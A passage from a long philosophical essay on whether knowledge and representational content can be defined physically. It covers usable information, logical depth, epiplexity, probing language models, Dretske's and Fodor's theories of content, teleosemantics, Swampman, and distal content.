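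The orbit model is therefore rather like the tide table, since it forecasts accurately without containing a law. The textbook states the law but makes no forecasts. Anyone who thinks the textbook contains more knowledge is presumably considering other questions, such as what would happen if a second star passed by. A prediction criterion can rank the textbook higher only if it specifies which questions count and includes some about situations that never arise.

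## Information that a limited reader can use

A student who has read a textbook can make forecasts that the textbook can't make itself. This suggests that an inert record holds knowledge only together with a decoder, which is a procedure or reader that turns a physical state into answers about the world. On this view, the textbook and the unread map hold knowledge because people could read them, even if nobody does.

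Flint objected that a powerful enough mind might derive chemistry from an ordinary rock. If the definition allows any decoder, the rock holds as much knowledge of chemistry as a chemistry textbook. A decoder could even have all of chemistry built in and ignore the rock. So the definition has to limit which decoders are allowed.

He also imagined two objects arriving from space. One is an artifact written to teach whoever finds it. It begins with pictures that any intelligent species could follow, which explain how to read a more finely printed passage, and so on, up to a theory of spaceship design. The other is a data recorder that has crossed the cosmos and stored enough for a clever enough mind to derive the same theory. Neither object makes predictions, and the recorder almost certainly matches the universe in more detail. An unlimited reader could get the theory from either, so the artifact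 is more useful only to limited readers.

### The best forecast a family of readers can make

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed measuring how much a record improves the best forecast available to a restricted family of readers, V. Each reader in V receives either a record or nothing (written ∅), and gives a probability to every possible answer. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. A reader that gave the truth a probability of one eighth loses 3 bits, and a reader that was certain of the truth loses nothing. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any reader in V can achieve with the record X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest without it. The usable information in X about Y is

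I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible reader, this equals mutual information.

We can calculate the information a limited reader can use exactly for the computer that encrypts an object's location by adding a random key. Suppose the computer now prints the key on the same slip as the encrypted number. The table compares weak readers, which can look at only one number on a slip, with stronger readers, which can look at both and subtract the key.

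| What the slip contains | Mutual information with the place (bits) | Usable by weak readers (bits) | Usable by stronger readers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The place, unencrypted | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The encrypted number and the key | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The encrypted number alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the object is in place 5 and the key is 6, the slip reads "3, 6", and neither number helps on its own. If a machine does the subtraction and prints 5, the information that weak readers can use rises from 0 to 3 bits, while the mutual information stays at 3 bits.

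Computation cannot raise mutual information, a result called the data processing inequality, because an unlimited reader of the original slip could do the same computation itself. A weak reader's family of procedures does not include subtracting and then reading, so the reader benefits when another machine does the subtraction first. The computation creates no new information, as *Data Checklist* (2024) notes, but it makes existing information more usable.

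Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA, a standard encryption scheme. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with whatever we want to predict. But a reader with realistic computing power learns almost nothing from the encrypted text until someone decrypts it.

Usable information can also rank the two vacuum cleaners as Flint wanted. If a reader can look up only one entry in a machine's memory, it gets about 2 bits about the owner's favourite room from the machine that kept only its conclusion, but 0.64 bits from the machine that recorded every evening. In the second case, the entry shows only where the owner sat on one evening. The two machines tie again for a reader that can count a hundred entries.

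*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single occasions, which compares a reader's loss with and without the record. For the camera that is wrong one time in ten, the best reader gives the stored answer a probability of 0.9. A correct reading then scores log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, and a wrong one scores about −2.32 bits. The average is still 0.53 bits, but we can now say that a particular reading was misleading. This still doesn't account for misrepresentation, because every false slip from the printer with crossed wires scores a full bit.

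The textbook on mechanics still scores zero. Xu and colleagues require that readers can always ignore the record, so any forecast a reader in V makes after seeing a given record can also be made by some reader in V that has seen nothing. A record that is the same in every run, as the textbook is, therefore adds no information.

### Logical depth

In the comments on his opening post, Flint pointed out that a random string and a statement of the fundamental laws of physics would both have high Kolmogorov complexity. He asked why only the laws would give a reader power over its environment. In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett had proposed logical depth, a measure that distinguishes the results of long computation from both noise and trivial order.

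Roughly, the logical depth of a string is the time a standard computer takes to produce it from its shortest program. A random string is shallow because its shortest program just contains the string and prints it. A long row of ones is also shallow because a short program prints it quickly. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) explains that the digits of π are deeper because their program is short but has to do a lot of calculation.

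But a program only a few bits longer than the shortest may run far faster, so Bennett added a significance level. In the version in *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008), the depth of a string at level b is the least time in which any program at most b bits longer than the shortest can produce it.

This helps explain why a tide table is valuable: it saves its owner a long calculation from a short description. Bennett also found that no deterministic process can quickly turn shallow objects into deep ones, which he called a slow-growth law. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he accordingly describes complex physical states as ones that would be implausible without a long causal history.

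The slow-growth law also shows a weakness in depth as a measure of knowledge. Anyone with the key can decrypt a tide table quickly, so if the plain table is deep and the key is short, the encrypted table must be nearly as deep. Depth therefore doesn't distinguish a readable copy from an unreadable one. Bennett (2013) himself spoke, in *Computation and Civilization*, of the irony of having information but lacking the computing ability to use it. Depth also doesn't require any connection with the environment. A table for an imaginary harbour can be as deep as one for a real harbour, and a list of coin tosses is shallow even if it is accurate.

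### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build the reader's computing limit into the measure. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible data X and runs within T steps. The best program is the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the number of bits still needed to specify the data. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that a reader with this budget can find. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, or what looks like noise to that reader.

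Fair coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a repeating pattern has little of either. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. Finzi and colleagues proved that if the generator is secure, its output has nearly maximal entropy and nearly constant epiplexity for readers whose running time grows no faster than some power of the string's length. A well-encrypted tide table should also look like noise to such readers, even though it is deep by Bennett's measure.

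Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A rough estimate is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss. They also use a slower, more rigorous method that trains a student network on samples from a teacher network. The rough method usually gives values several times larger, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly.

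In one experiment, networks had to predict a row of 64 on-or-off cells after 48 steps of a fixed rule. Rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, gave little epiplexity or entropy. Rule 30 gave maximal entropy but no epiplexity, and rule 54 gave a good deal of both. All three rules are equally short, so a rule's length doesn't determine how much a limited reader can learn from the data it generates.

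In another experiment, networks trained on chess games that showed either the moves first or the final board first. Predicting the moves from the board is harder than the reverse, and the board-first order had higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, both groups of networks solved chess puzzles equally well, but the board-first group was significantly better at judging which side had the advantage. Among natural datasets, web text had the most epiplexity and a collection of small images had the least. Over 99 per cent of the images' information counted as random.

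A more powerful reader can find less structure. With a limited computing budget, networks predicting rule 54 seemed to learn a growing number of patterns and how they collide. Above a certain budget, epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because the networks could now apply the simple rule step by step. If epiplexity measured knowledge, a reader that discovered the underlying law would know less than one that had learned many special cases.

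Epiplexity measures how much there is to learn from data, whatever the data are about. A record of games with invented rules could score as highly as a record of real events, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a high score does not guarantee success on any particular task. They also define a version in which the program can consult a fixed string. If the data are planetary orbits and the string is a textbook on mechanics, a program that can read the textbook need not contain the laws itself, so the combined length may fall. This version can therefore assign a value to the textbook even though the textbook is the same in every run, which neither mutual information nor Xu and colleagues' measure can do.

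### What a probe's success shows

A probe is a limited reader of a network's activations. Xu and colleagues showed that, for linear readers with a fixed spread of error, usable information equals R² times the variance of the quantity they predict. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² of 0.91 for places in Llama-2 therefore in effect measures what linear readers can use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a network could hold the same facts in a tangled form, with high mutual information but little usable information.

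A probe can also score highly because of what it has itself learned during training. Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, an early language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can do well on this only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their figures for ELMo's first layer.

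| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do almost equally well on parts of speech, but the large one is much better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. The choice of measure also affects comparisons between layers. On the second layer, a linear probe had slightly lower accuracy (96.6 per cent) but higher selectivity (31.4) than on the first. This may be because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

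Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe, because a weaker one gives a looser lower bound on the mutual information they are trying to estimate. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is part of knowing a language.

BERT, another early language model, computes its activations from a sentence. If different sentences always give different activations, then by the data processing inequality the activations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about the language and nothing about BERT. In practice, BERT's activations gave higher estimates of information about parts of speech than simple word vectors in only five of eleven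 languages, and some estimates of the gain were negative, which the true values cannot be. They attributed this to limited training data and called for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract, which they said was lacking, with the possible exception of Xu and colleagues' work.

Hewitt and Liang seem closer on this point to what a definition of knowledge needs. A measure that gives BERT no credit for analysing a sentence has the same fault as one that gives the sealed computer no credit for reasoning about its pictures. But their control task is imperfect because it assumes that only the probe can learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this after a prompted language model reached 74 per cent accuracy on such a task. The labels depend on word identity, which a model's activations normally encode, so success still depends partly on the activations.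 *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counted the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, so a probe that must memorise a long list scores worse.

Researchers still use selectivity, but they now design controls for the shortcuts in their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Each probe was scored by how often it ranked a successful state above a failed one. All 50 probes beat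 the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain the probes' scores.

### Knowledge relative to a reader

If knowledge is usable information, the slip that reads "3, 6" holds 3 bits of knowledge for one reader and none for another. Flint resisted this. He thought people could probably decode the cosmic data recorder given enough time, and asked whether there would then be no objective difference between a painstaking account of a battle and a book of carelessly assembled stories about it.

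One could reply that knowledge can be relative to a reader without being a matter of opinion. Once we specify the record, the family of readers and how often each situation occurs, the amount of usable information is a matter of fact. Anyone able to read both books will normally learn more about the battle from the careful one. The recorder isn't a problem either, because readers with more time form a different family. For the vacuum cleaner, the natural choice of reader is the rest of the machine, with whatever time and memory it has. But a map on the seabed has no such reader, and someone examining Flint's shipping container would first have to find the reader inside it.

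Another reply is to fix a standard reader, such as a universal computer with a time limit. Changing the computer alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, and logical depth by at most a multiplicative factor, according to *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015). The constant can still be large. A computer with a chemistry textbook built in could print it in response to a one-bit command. The constant hardly matters for a record much longer than the textbook, but for a slip of paper it can outweigh everything else in the measurement. We must also choose a time limit, unless we plot usable information against the computing time the reader is allowed. The teaching artifact's curve would rise early and the recorder's much later, which would show Flint's contrast without favouring one time limit.

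Chris_Leong, commenting on Flint's opening post, suggested looking for the simplest interpretation under which a system represents certain facts. This penalises a decoder with chemistry built in, because such a decoder is long. It does not penalise a short program that searches through possible theories for a trillion years, so Flint's rock might still pass. Adding a time limit t to the measure that Chloe Thompson proposed and then doubted gives

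Kₜ(x) − Kₜ(x|r)

where the subscript means that programs must finish within t steps, with or without the record r to consult. The artifact may then score higher than an ordinary textbook on spaceship design, because a program that uses the textbook must include enough English to read it, while the artifact supplies its own instructions. Someone still has to choose x, the facts that the record is supposed to help with. Chris_Leong expected their importance to vary greatly with context and goal, and doubted that knowledge independent of any goal would have a nice definition.

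## Reliable indication and the possibility of error

Usable information depends on who is reading. Fred Dretske wanted a kind of information that doesn't, one that a printed page or a magnetic disk can hold even if nobody knows how to extract it. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) he tried to explain knowledge and belief in terms of it. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

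P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. The mention of knowledge looks circular, but Dretske replies that we can apply the definition again to whatever k contains, and so on back to a receiver that knew nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses a tree stump with twelve rings. The tree could have lived for more or fewer years, but if trees of this kind add exactly one ring a year, the rings make it certain that it lived for twelve. The stump therefore carries the information that the tree was twelve years old. Similarly, a fuel gauge that reads a quarter full carries the information that there is fuel in the tank, if it never gives this reading when the tank is empty. A driver who has just filled the tank doesn't get that information from the gauge,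 because the probability that there was fuel in the tank was already 1.

Mutual information is an average over many runs, but Dretske's definition applies to a particular signal and specifies what the signal indicates. It is also stricter, so a reading of "heads" from the camera that is wrong one time in ten doesn't carry the information that the coin shows heads, because it makes heads only 0.9 probable. Nor does a signal carry information about something it matches only by coincidence. A thermometer that reads 22 °C carries information about the room it is in, but not about another room that happens to be just as warm.

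### Channel conditions

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a horse and the information that it is brown, but not the information that it is a brown horse. The signal could make each of the first two 0.91 probable and the combination less than 0.9 probable. Second, information would be lost as it was passed along. If a photocopy makes it 0.91 probable that the original contains a certain statement, and the original makes it 0.91 probable that the statement is true, the photocopy may make the statement only about 0.83 probable. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the link between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you cannot know from this alone that the ball is red.

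In *Probability and information*, Suppes considered the requirement a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan. No real instrument seems to meet it, since a wire in the fuel gauge could come loose or a prankster could tamper with the needle. Dretske answers by holding certain conditions fixed when calculating the probabilities. He calls these the channel conditions, and they include the sound wiring of the gauge. If every conceivable fault counted as a possibility, nothing would carry information, just as no refrigerator would be empty if air molecules counted as contents.

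Dretske admits that the choice of channel conditions is partly pragmatic, which is a bigger problem for a physical definition than it was for him. The marks that light leaves on the searching computer's case may determine the object's location with probability 1 if we hold everything else fixed, but if we hold nothing fixed, even the computer's memory doesn't determine it with that probability.

### Beliefs that information causes

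Dretske grants that voltmeters and radios carry plenty of information, but carrying information is not enough for knowledge. On his definition, as set out by Jaeger (2004), a subject knows that s is F if and only if the subject believes that s is F and the information that s is F causes or sustains this belief. Dretske applies the definition only to perceptual knowledge of facts that might have been otherwise, so it does not cover the laws in the mechanics textbook.

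Information causes a belief when the physical property that carries the information produces the belief. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe your friend has arrived, you know that your friend has arrived. If any knocking would have convinced you, you don't know it, even if your friend is at the door. The knocking may also frighten a fly, but the information doesn't cause the fright, because any other knocking would have frightened the fly too.

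This definition avoids Gettier's cases. Smith was justified in believing something false and inferred a truth from it, but no signal can carry the information that something is true when it is false. Dretske also held that recognising something requires discarding other information, which favours the vacuum cleaner that kept only its conclusion. A computer that recognises the letter A in any size or colour has to ignore both, and one that only passed on its input would not recognise anything.

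### The horse and the cow on a dark night

A state can carry the information that s is F only if s is F, whereas someone can believe that s is F when it is not. An account of belief must therefore explain what a belief's content is when the belief is false.

Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of this difficulty in 1984 and called it the disjunction problem. Suppose that a brain state normally occurs when a person sees a horse, but that a cow on a dark night sometimes triggers it too. We would like to say that the person has mistaken a cow for a horse. But if horses cause 95 of every 100 occurrences and cows cause the other 5, the state makes it only 0.95 probable that a horse is there, but certain that a horse or a cow is there. If the state means whatever it indicates, it means "horse or cow", and the person who saw the cow made no mistake. We can add any other cause to the list in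 the same way, so the person is never mistaken.

Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. With a threshold of 0.9, the state would indicate a horse and be wrong 5 times in 100. But it would also indicate "horse or cow", and the definition gives no reason to prefer the first reading to the second. The same problem arises for the printer with crossed wires. Every slip that reads "tails" reliably indicates heads, so by this standard the printer makes no mistakes.

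### Content from learning

Dretske answered that a state's content is the information it came to carry during learning. Adults show a child some birds and some other things, and correct the child's mistakes, until a state in the child's head responds reliably to birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same kind of state has occurred with the same content, so the belief is false. Dretske compared this to blue ink on a map, which means water even where a careless mapmaker has used it for dry land.

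Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning ends. This is less of a problem for many trained networks, because their developers fix the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before release. His other objection applies equally to networks and children. Suppose the learner never came across a cow on a dark night during training, but one would have triggered the same state as a horse if it had appeared. We could then say that the learner acquired "horse or cow on a dark night" and has applied it correctly ever since. The teacher meant to teach "horse", but a theory that relies on what the teacher meant assumes the kind of content it was supposed to explain.

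Dretske's treatment of a similar case makes this problem worse. All water contains oxygen atoms, so every sample used to teach a child "water" carries the information that oxygen is present. Dretske says that the child has still learned "water" and not "oxygen", which we can show by testing the child on rust or air. But if responses to new samples can show that the content isn't "oxygen", then a positive response to the cow should be evidence that the content isn't "horse".

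### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor published his own solution in 1987. His idea was that cows trigger the state only because horses do, while horses would trigger it whether or not cows did. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a state R means X if it meets three conditions:

- It is a law that Xs cause R.
- If anything else causes R, its doing so depends on Xs causing R, but not the other way round.
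- The dependence holds at a single time, so breaking the first law would immediately break the others.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivating doesn't mean food.

If horses no longer triggered the person's state, cows presumably wouldn't either. If the person's night vision improved, cows would stop triggering it but horses would continue to. The state therefore means "horse", and it is a mistake when a cow triggers it. This looks promising as a physical definition because it uses only causes and laws and does not depend on the past.

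It is hard to explain why the cow's effect should depend on the horse's without assuming that the state already means "horse" and that the person mistakes the cow for one. A cow on a dark night triggers the state because its outline resembles a horse's. If horses came to look like giraffes, they would stop triggering the state, but the cow still would. Fodor would have to rule out this way of breaking the link between horses and the state without appealing to what the state means.

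Adams and Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that drugs and microelectrodes are another exception, since they can produce a brain state directly, whatever effect horses have. Researchers can likewise set an artificial network's activations to any values, so on a strict reading of the second condition, no state of such a network would mean anything.

### Biological function and the frog

Hearts have the function of pumping blood, and a heart that has stopped still has that function. A theory of content needs a similar standard that a state can fail to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* treats as dominant the view that a thing's function is what things of its type were selected for. Hearts also thump, but thumping isn't their function, because pumping is what helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Natural selection has no intentions, so functions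 of this kind don't seem to presuppose content.

Dretske later adopted this idea, and said that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. But a state cannot be selected for indicating horses unless it indicates them at the time, and on his strict definition of indication, it must then never occur without a horse throughout the period of selection. On Ruth Millikan's less demanding theory, a state's content is the condition that had to hold for the systems that use the state to do what they were selected for. Beavers slap their tails on the water as a warning, and the splash means danger because diving for cover helped only when there was danger. The warning didn't have to be reliable, as long as it was right often enough to be worth heeding.

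The standard test case is the frog, which darts out its tongue at small, dark things that move past its eyes. These are mostly flies, but it will snap at a pellet too. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state means that there is food there, because snapping helped frogs only when they caught food. Karen Neander instead ties content to what the visual system was selected to respond to. The system can't detect nutritional value, so it cannot have been selected for detecting it. Neander concludes that the state means something like "small, dark and moving", which makes the frog right about the pellet. She still allows for error, since a frog with brain damage may try to catch an experimenter's hand.

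| What triggers the state | If content is whatever the state indicates | Millikan | Neander |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A pellet | Correct | False | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand, for a brain-damaged frog | Correct | False | False |

Fodor argued that selection can't determine whether a frog's perceptual state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If the two always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at either was equally useful. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, which is why we can say that hearts were selected for pumping and not for the thumping sound that accompanies it. But in the frog's case both properties were causes. Frogs caught flies because the flies were small, dark and moving, and survived because the flies were nutritious.

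Paul Pietroski devised a difficult case for Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation allows some of them to see red. These kimu enjoy red so much that they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the new brain state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Yet a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there.

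Millikan accepts that the tortoise's state means "food". She asks how else a tortoise could think that there is food ahead, since it can't see that something is nutritious. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, "red", but it covers only perception. It can't explain thoughts about tomorrow, because tomorrow's events can't have caused those thoughts.

Neander's theory is probably easier to turn into a physical test, because experiments on living frogs can show what they detect, and this limits what their ancestors' visual systems could have been selected for. Other philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, accept that what the frog represents is indeterminate. That seems reasonable for frogs, but it means there may be no fact about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

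### Task functions

Nicholas Shea, who requires a system to exploit the match between its internal map and the world, has a broader account of what counts as success. He says that a system has a task function when it robustly produces some outcome and a suitable process has stabilised the behaviour because it led to that outcome. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) describes the three processes that Shea discusses: natural selection, learning from feedback, and a behaviour's contribution to the survival of the individual that produces it. Shea also allows for functions that come from design.

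A person can therefore have states about things that never affected their ancestors. The frog's snapping at small black flying things persisted because those things tended to be flies, so the frog fails when it catches something else. But catching flies, getting food and staying alive all helped the behaviour to persist, and it is not obvious which of them the frog's state is about. More basically, Shea's account, like Millikan's and Neander's, makes content depend on the past.

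### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by accident to form an exact physical duplicate of him, Swampman. The duplicate talks about philosophy and goes home to Davidson's family, and nobody notices the difference. But it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions depend on past selection or learning, its brain states have no functions and therefore no content, so when it says "it's raining", it does not have a belief that could be true or false.

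Many people find it very hard to accept that Swampman has no beliefs. Dretske tried to weaken their intuition by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of his old car, except that the needle on the duplicate's "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody designed the gauge to measure anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, even if we are at first inclined to call it broken. Dretske thought we should likewise give up our initial judgment that Swampman has beliefs.

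Millikan and Neander argue that intuitions about Swampman can't refute a theory of what content is. If people who knew no chemistry had called some other clear liquid "water", that would not have shown that water isn't H₂O. But being H₂O helps to explain how water behaves, whereas Swampman's lack of a history makes no difference to what he does next.

According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that a newly created Swampman would not immediately have settled content, but his account allows content to develop later, once the duplicate has learned from feedback or behaved in ways that helped it survive.

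If any of these theories is right, we can't tell what a region's states mean by examining only its present physics. Two regions could match atom for atom and differ in content. A physical definition is still possible, since selection and learning are physical processes, but it would have to mention the past. In classical mechanics the present microstate of a closed system determines its earlier ones, so someone testing Flint's shipping container could in principle work out what happened inside it. This wouldn't reveal how a frog's ancestors evolved before anyone sealed the container. The method also wouldn't work on a Game of Life board, because different boards can lead to the same next board. Two boards could be identical from now on even though one went through a long process of selection and the other began as a chance arrangement.

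For Flint's practical purpose, history seems to be the wrong thing to look for. A robot vacuum cleaner that came together by chance, with an accurate model of its owner's psychology, would be just as worrying as one that had acquired the model through training. Defenders of these theories can reply that such accidents never happen. That is a good reason not to worry about them in practice, but a weaker defence of a definition, which has to give the right answer about possible cases as well as actual ones.

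### Training in place of selection

Language models did not evolve biologically, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that it will be hard to account for them with any theory on which only evolution fixes content. Training is the obvious substitute. Millikan, Papineau and Dretske all allowed processes other than genetic evolution to create functions, but there is no agreement on which processes count. Training usually adjusts a single network step by step, without a population of competitors, so it is selection only in a loose sense. But training fits the theory better than evolution in one respect, because it can adjust every weight in a network, while Fodor doubted that natural selection could act on details as fine as the firing of particular neurons.

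Williams argues that a model's task depends on how it was trained. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of existing text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights when it is wrong. This process does nothing to discourage the most likely continuation of a sentence when that continuation is false. The model's task is therefore to produce probable text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. If people reject answers because they are false, the falsity of those answers helps to change the model. Williams concludes that such a model can acquire the task of answering truthfully.

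He illustrates the difference by supposing that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. Hardly anyone has heard the news, and nobody retrains the model, so its output still gives Warsaw as the capital. That output is a success if the task is to predict what people write, but a failure if the task is to answer the question correctly. Two models with identical weights could therefore differ in whether they are wrong, if different kinds of training had produced those weights, and examining the weights alone would not reveal the difference.

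Fodor's objection about the teacher also applies to human feedback. The raters notice that an answer is false only because they understand it, so this source of content depends on minds that already have content. Human feedback also has a version of the frog problem. If Poland had moved its capital before the raters began work, and they hadn't heard about it, they would have rewarded "Warsaw". Truth affected the model only through the second network's estimate of the raters' approval, so we could equally say that the model's task is to give answers that people approve of. Replacing the raters with a program that tests code written by the model would avoid the first problem but not the second, because code can pass the tests without working properly.

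*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more general objection. It accepts that natural selection does not presuppose content, but argues that selection can give a state content only if some later process already uses the state in the right organised way. The paper argues that this organised use itself presupposes content. This is a serious objection to using function to explain how content first arose, but it is less damaging to a definition, which could avoid circularity by describing the organised use in physical terms, though that appears difficult.

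Even if training fixes the task of the whole model, it does not settle what the model's internal states are about. Williams points out that a model trained only to predict text might still represent the real capitals of countries. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the right answer and move away from it. Or it might rely only on which words tend to occur together. He proposes testing this with countries for which the real capital and the word statistics point to different cities. "Australia", for instance, probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Researchers would alter the model's activations to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improved its performance more.

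Williams describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues that comes close to this. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then shifted the activations towards or away from the values the probes linked to the city's true position. Shifting them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting them closer helped only slightly. Unlike a probe score, this result is evidence that a model uses its spatial directions, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the models instead rely on word statistics. They also marked the answers against real geography, although both models had learned only by predicting text. If Williams is right about what such models are for, Chen and colleagues should instead have measured how probable the answers were as text.

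## Whether a state is about the object or the sensor

Text is a language model's only link to real cities, so any state of the model that correlates with a city's position also correlates with what people have written about the city. Perception is similar. When someone looks at a chair, light from it forms an image on the retina, signals travel along the optic nerve, and the brain changes state. The new state correlates with the chair, the light, the image and the signals. Its content is distal if it is about the chair, and proximal if it is about something nearer the brain, such as the image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we must represent the chair as a solid object some way off, or we wouldn't try to walk over and sit on it. Correlation alone doesn't explain how we represent the chair rather than the image, since the brain state correlates with both.

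When a frog sees a fly, the problem of distal content is whether the frog's visual state is about the fly or only about the frog's own retina. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* separates this problem from the dispute about whether the state means "food" or "small, dark and moving". Both sides in that dispute agree that the state is about the fly, but disagree about which of the fly's properties it represents.

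### The bacterium and the bar magnet

Fred Dretske's 1986 example is a kind of ocean bacterium that thrives only without oxygen. It contains tiny magnets called magnetosomes that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the Northern Hemisphere, the field slopes downwards to the north, so a bacterium that follows its magnets ends up in sediment with almost no oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium may swim upwards and die.

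Dretske wanted an example of a mistake that didn't depend on anybody's interpretation, but whether the bar magnet causes a mistake depends on what function the bacterium's magnets have. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free water or the Earth's magnetic north, the bar magnet makes them misrepresent where it is. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local field, they are working correctly, even though they lead the bacterium the wrong way. Natural selection doesn't seem to favour any one of these descriptions, because bacteria that found oxygen-free water did so by following the local field.

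A second detector wouldn't settle what the bacterium's internal state is about. Even if the bacterium could also find deep water by sensing the lack of light, the state could still have the function of indicating "local magnetic north or reduced light".

One could reply that a bacterium is too simple to represent anything, but that doesn't help with people and chairs. Artiga also argues, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, that many simple detectors are genuine representations, partly because treating them as such helps to explain behaviour.

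### Choosing the strongest correlation

One way to choose among the candidates is to pick whatever the state depends on most. Artiga and Sebastián examine several theories of this kind in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. On Usher's version, a state represents an object if the object makes that state more probable than any other object does, and the state makes the object more probable than any other state does. Eliasmith picks the set of causally related events that has the highest statistical dependence with the state.

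Such theories allow for occasional mistakes, since the state doesn't have to guarantee that the object is there. But in a chain from an object O to a sensor S to an internal state M, the data processing inequality gives

I(O;M) ≤ I(S;M)

so the state can never share more information with the object than with the sensor. Consider the camera that is wrong about the coin one time in ten. If the errors occur in its sensor and the memory cell copies the sensor's signal exactly, the cell shares 0.53 bits with the coin and a full bit with the signal. A better sensor would narrow the gap, but even a perfect one would only produce a tie.

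Artiga and Sebastián similarly object that these theories assign proximal contents where distal ones are correct. Rupert's version avoids part of this problem by considering only natural kinds, such as species. This restriction would presumably exclude signals in a sensor, but it would also exclude chairs.

Restricting the candidates to distant objects doesn't always pick out the right object either. Drone flies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. As drone flies become more common, bees may evolve to look slightly less like typical bees. The predator's "bee" state would then respond more reliably to drone flies than to bees, so on Usher's theory it could no longer represent bees. If it represented drone flies, it would be hard to explain why the predator refuses a harmless meal. Artiga and Sebastián also object to saying that it represents bee-like appearances,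 because people can certainly think about bees, and could still do so even if they mistook drone flies for bees most of the time.

### Three sensors and a vote

Now suppose that three sensors observe the coin. Each is wrong one time in ten, independently of the others, and the machine's memory cell takes the value that at least two of them report. The probability that the cell is right about the coin is

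0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The cell differs from a particular sensor only when the other two both disagree with that sensor. This has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, so the cell matches any one sensor 91 per cent of the time.

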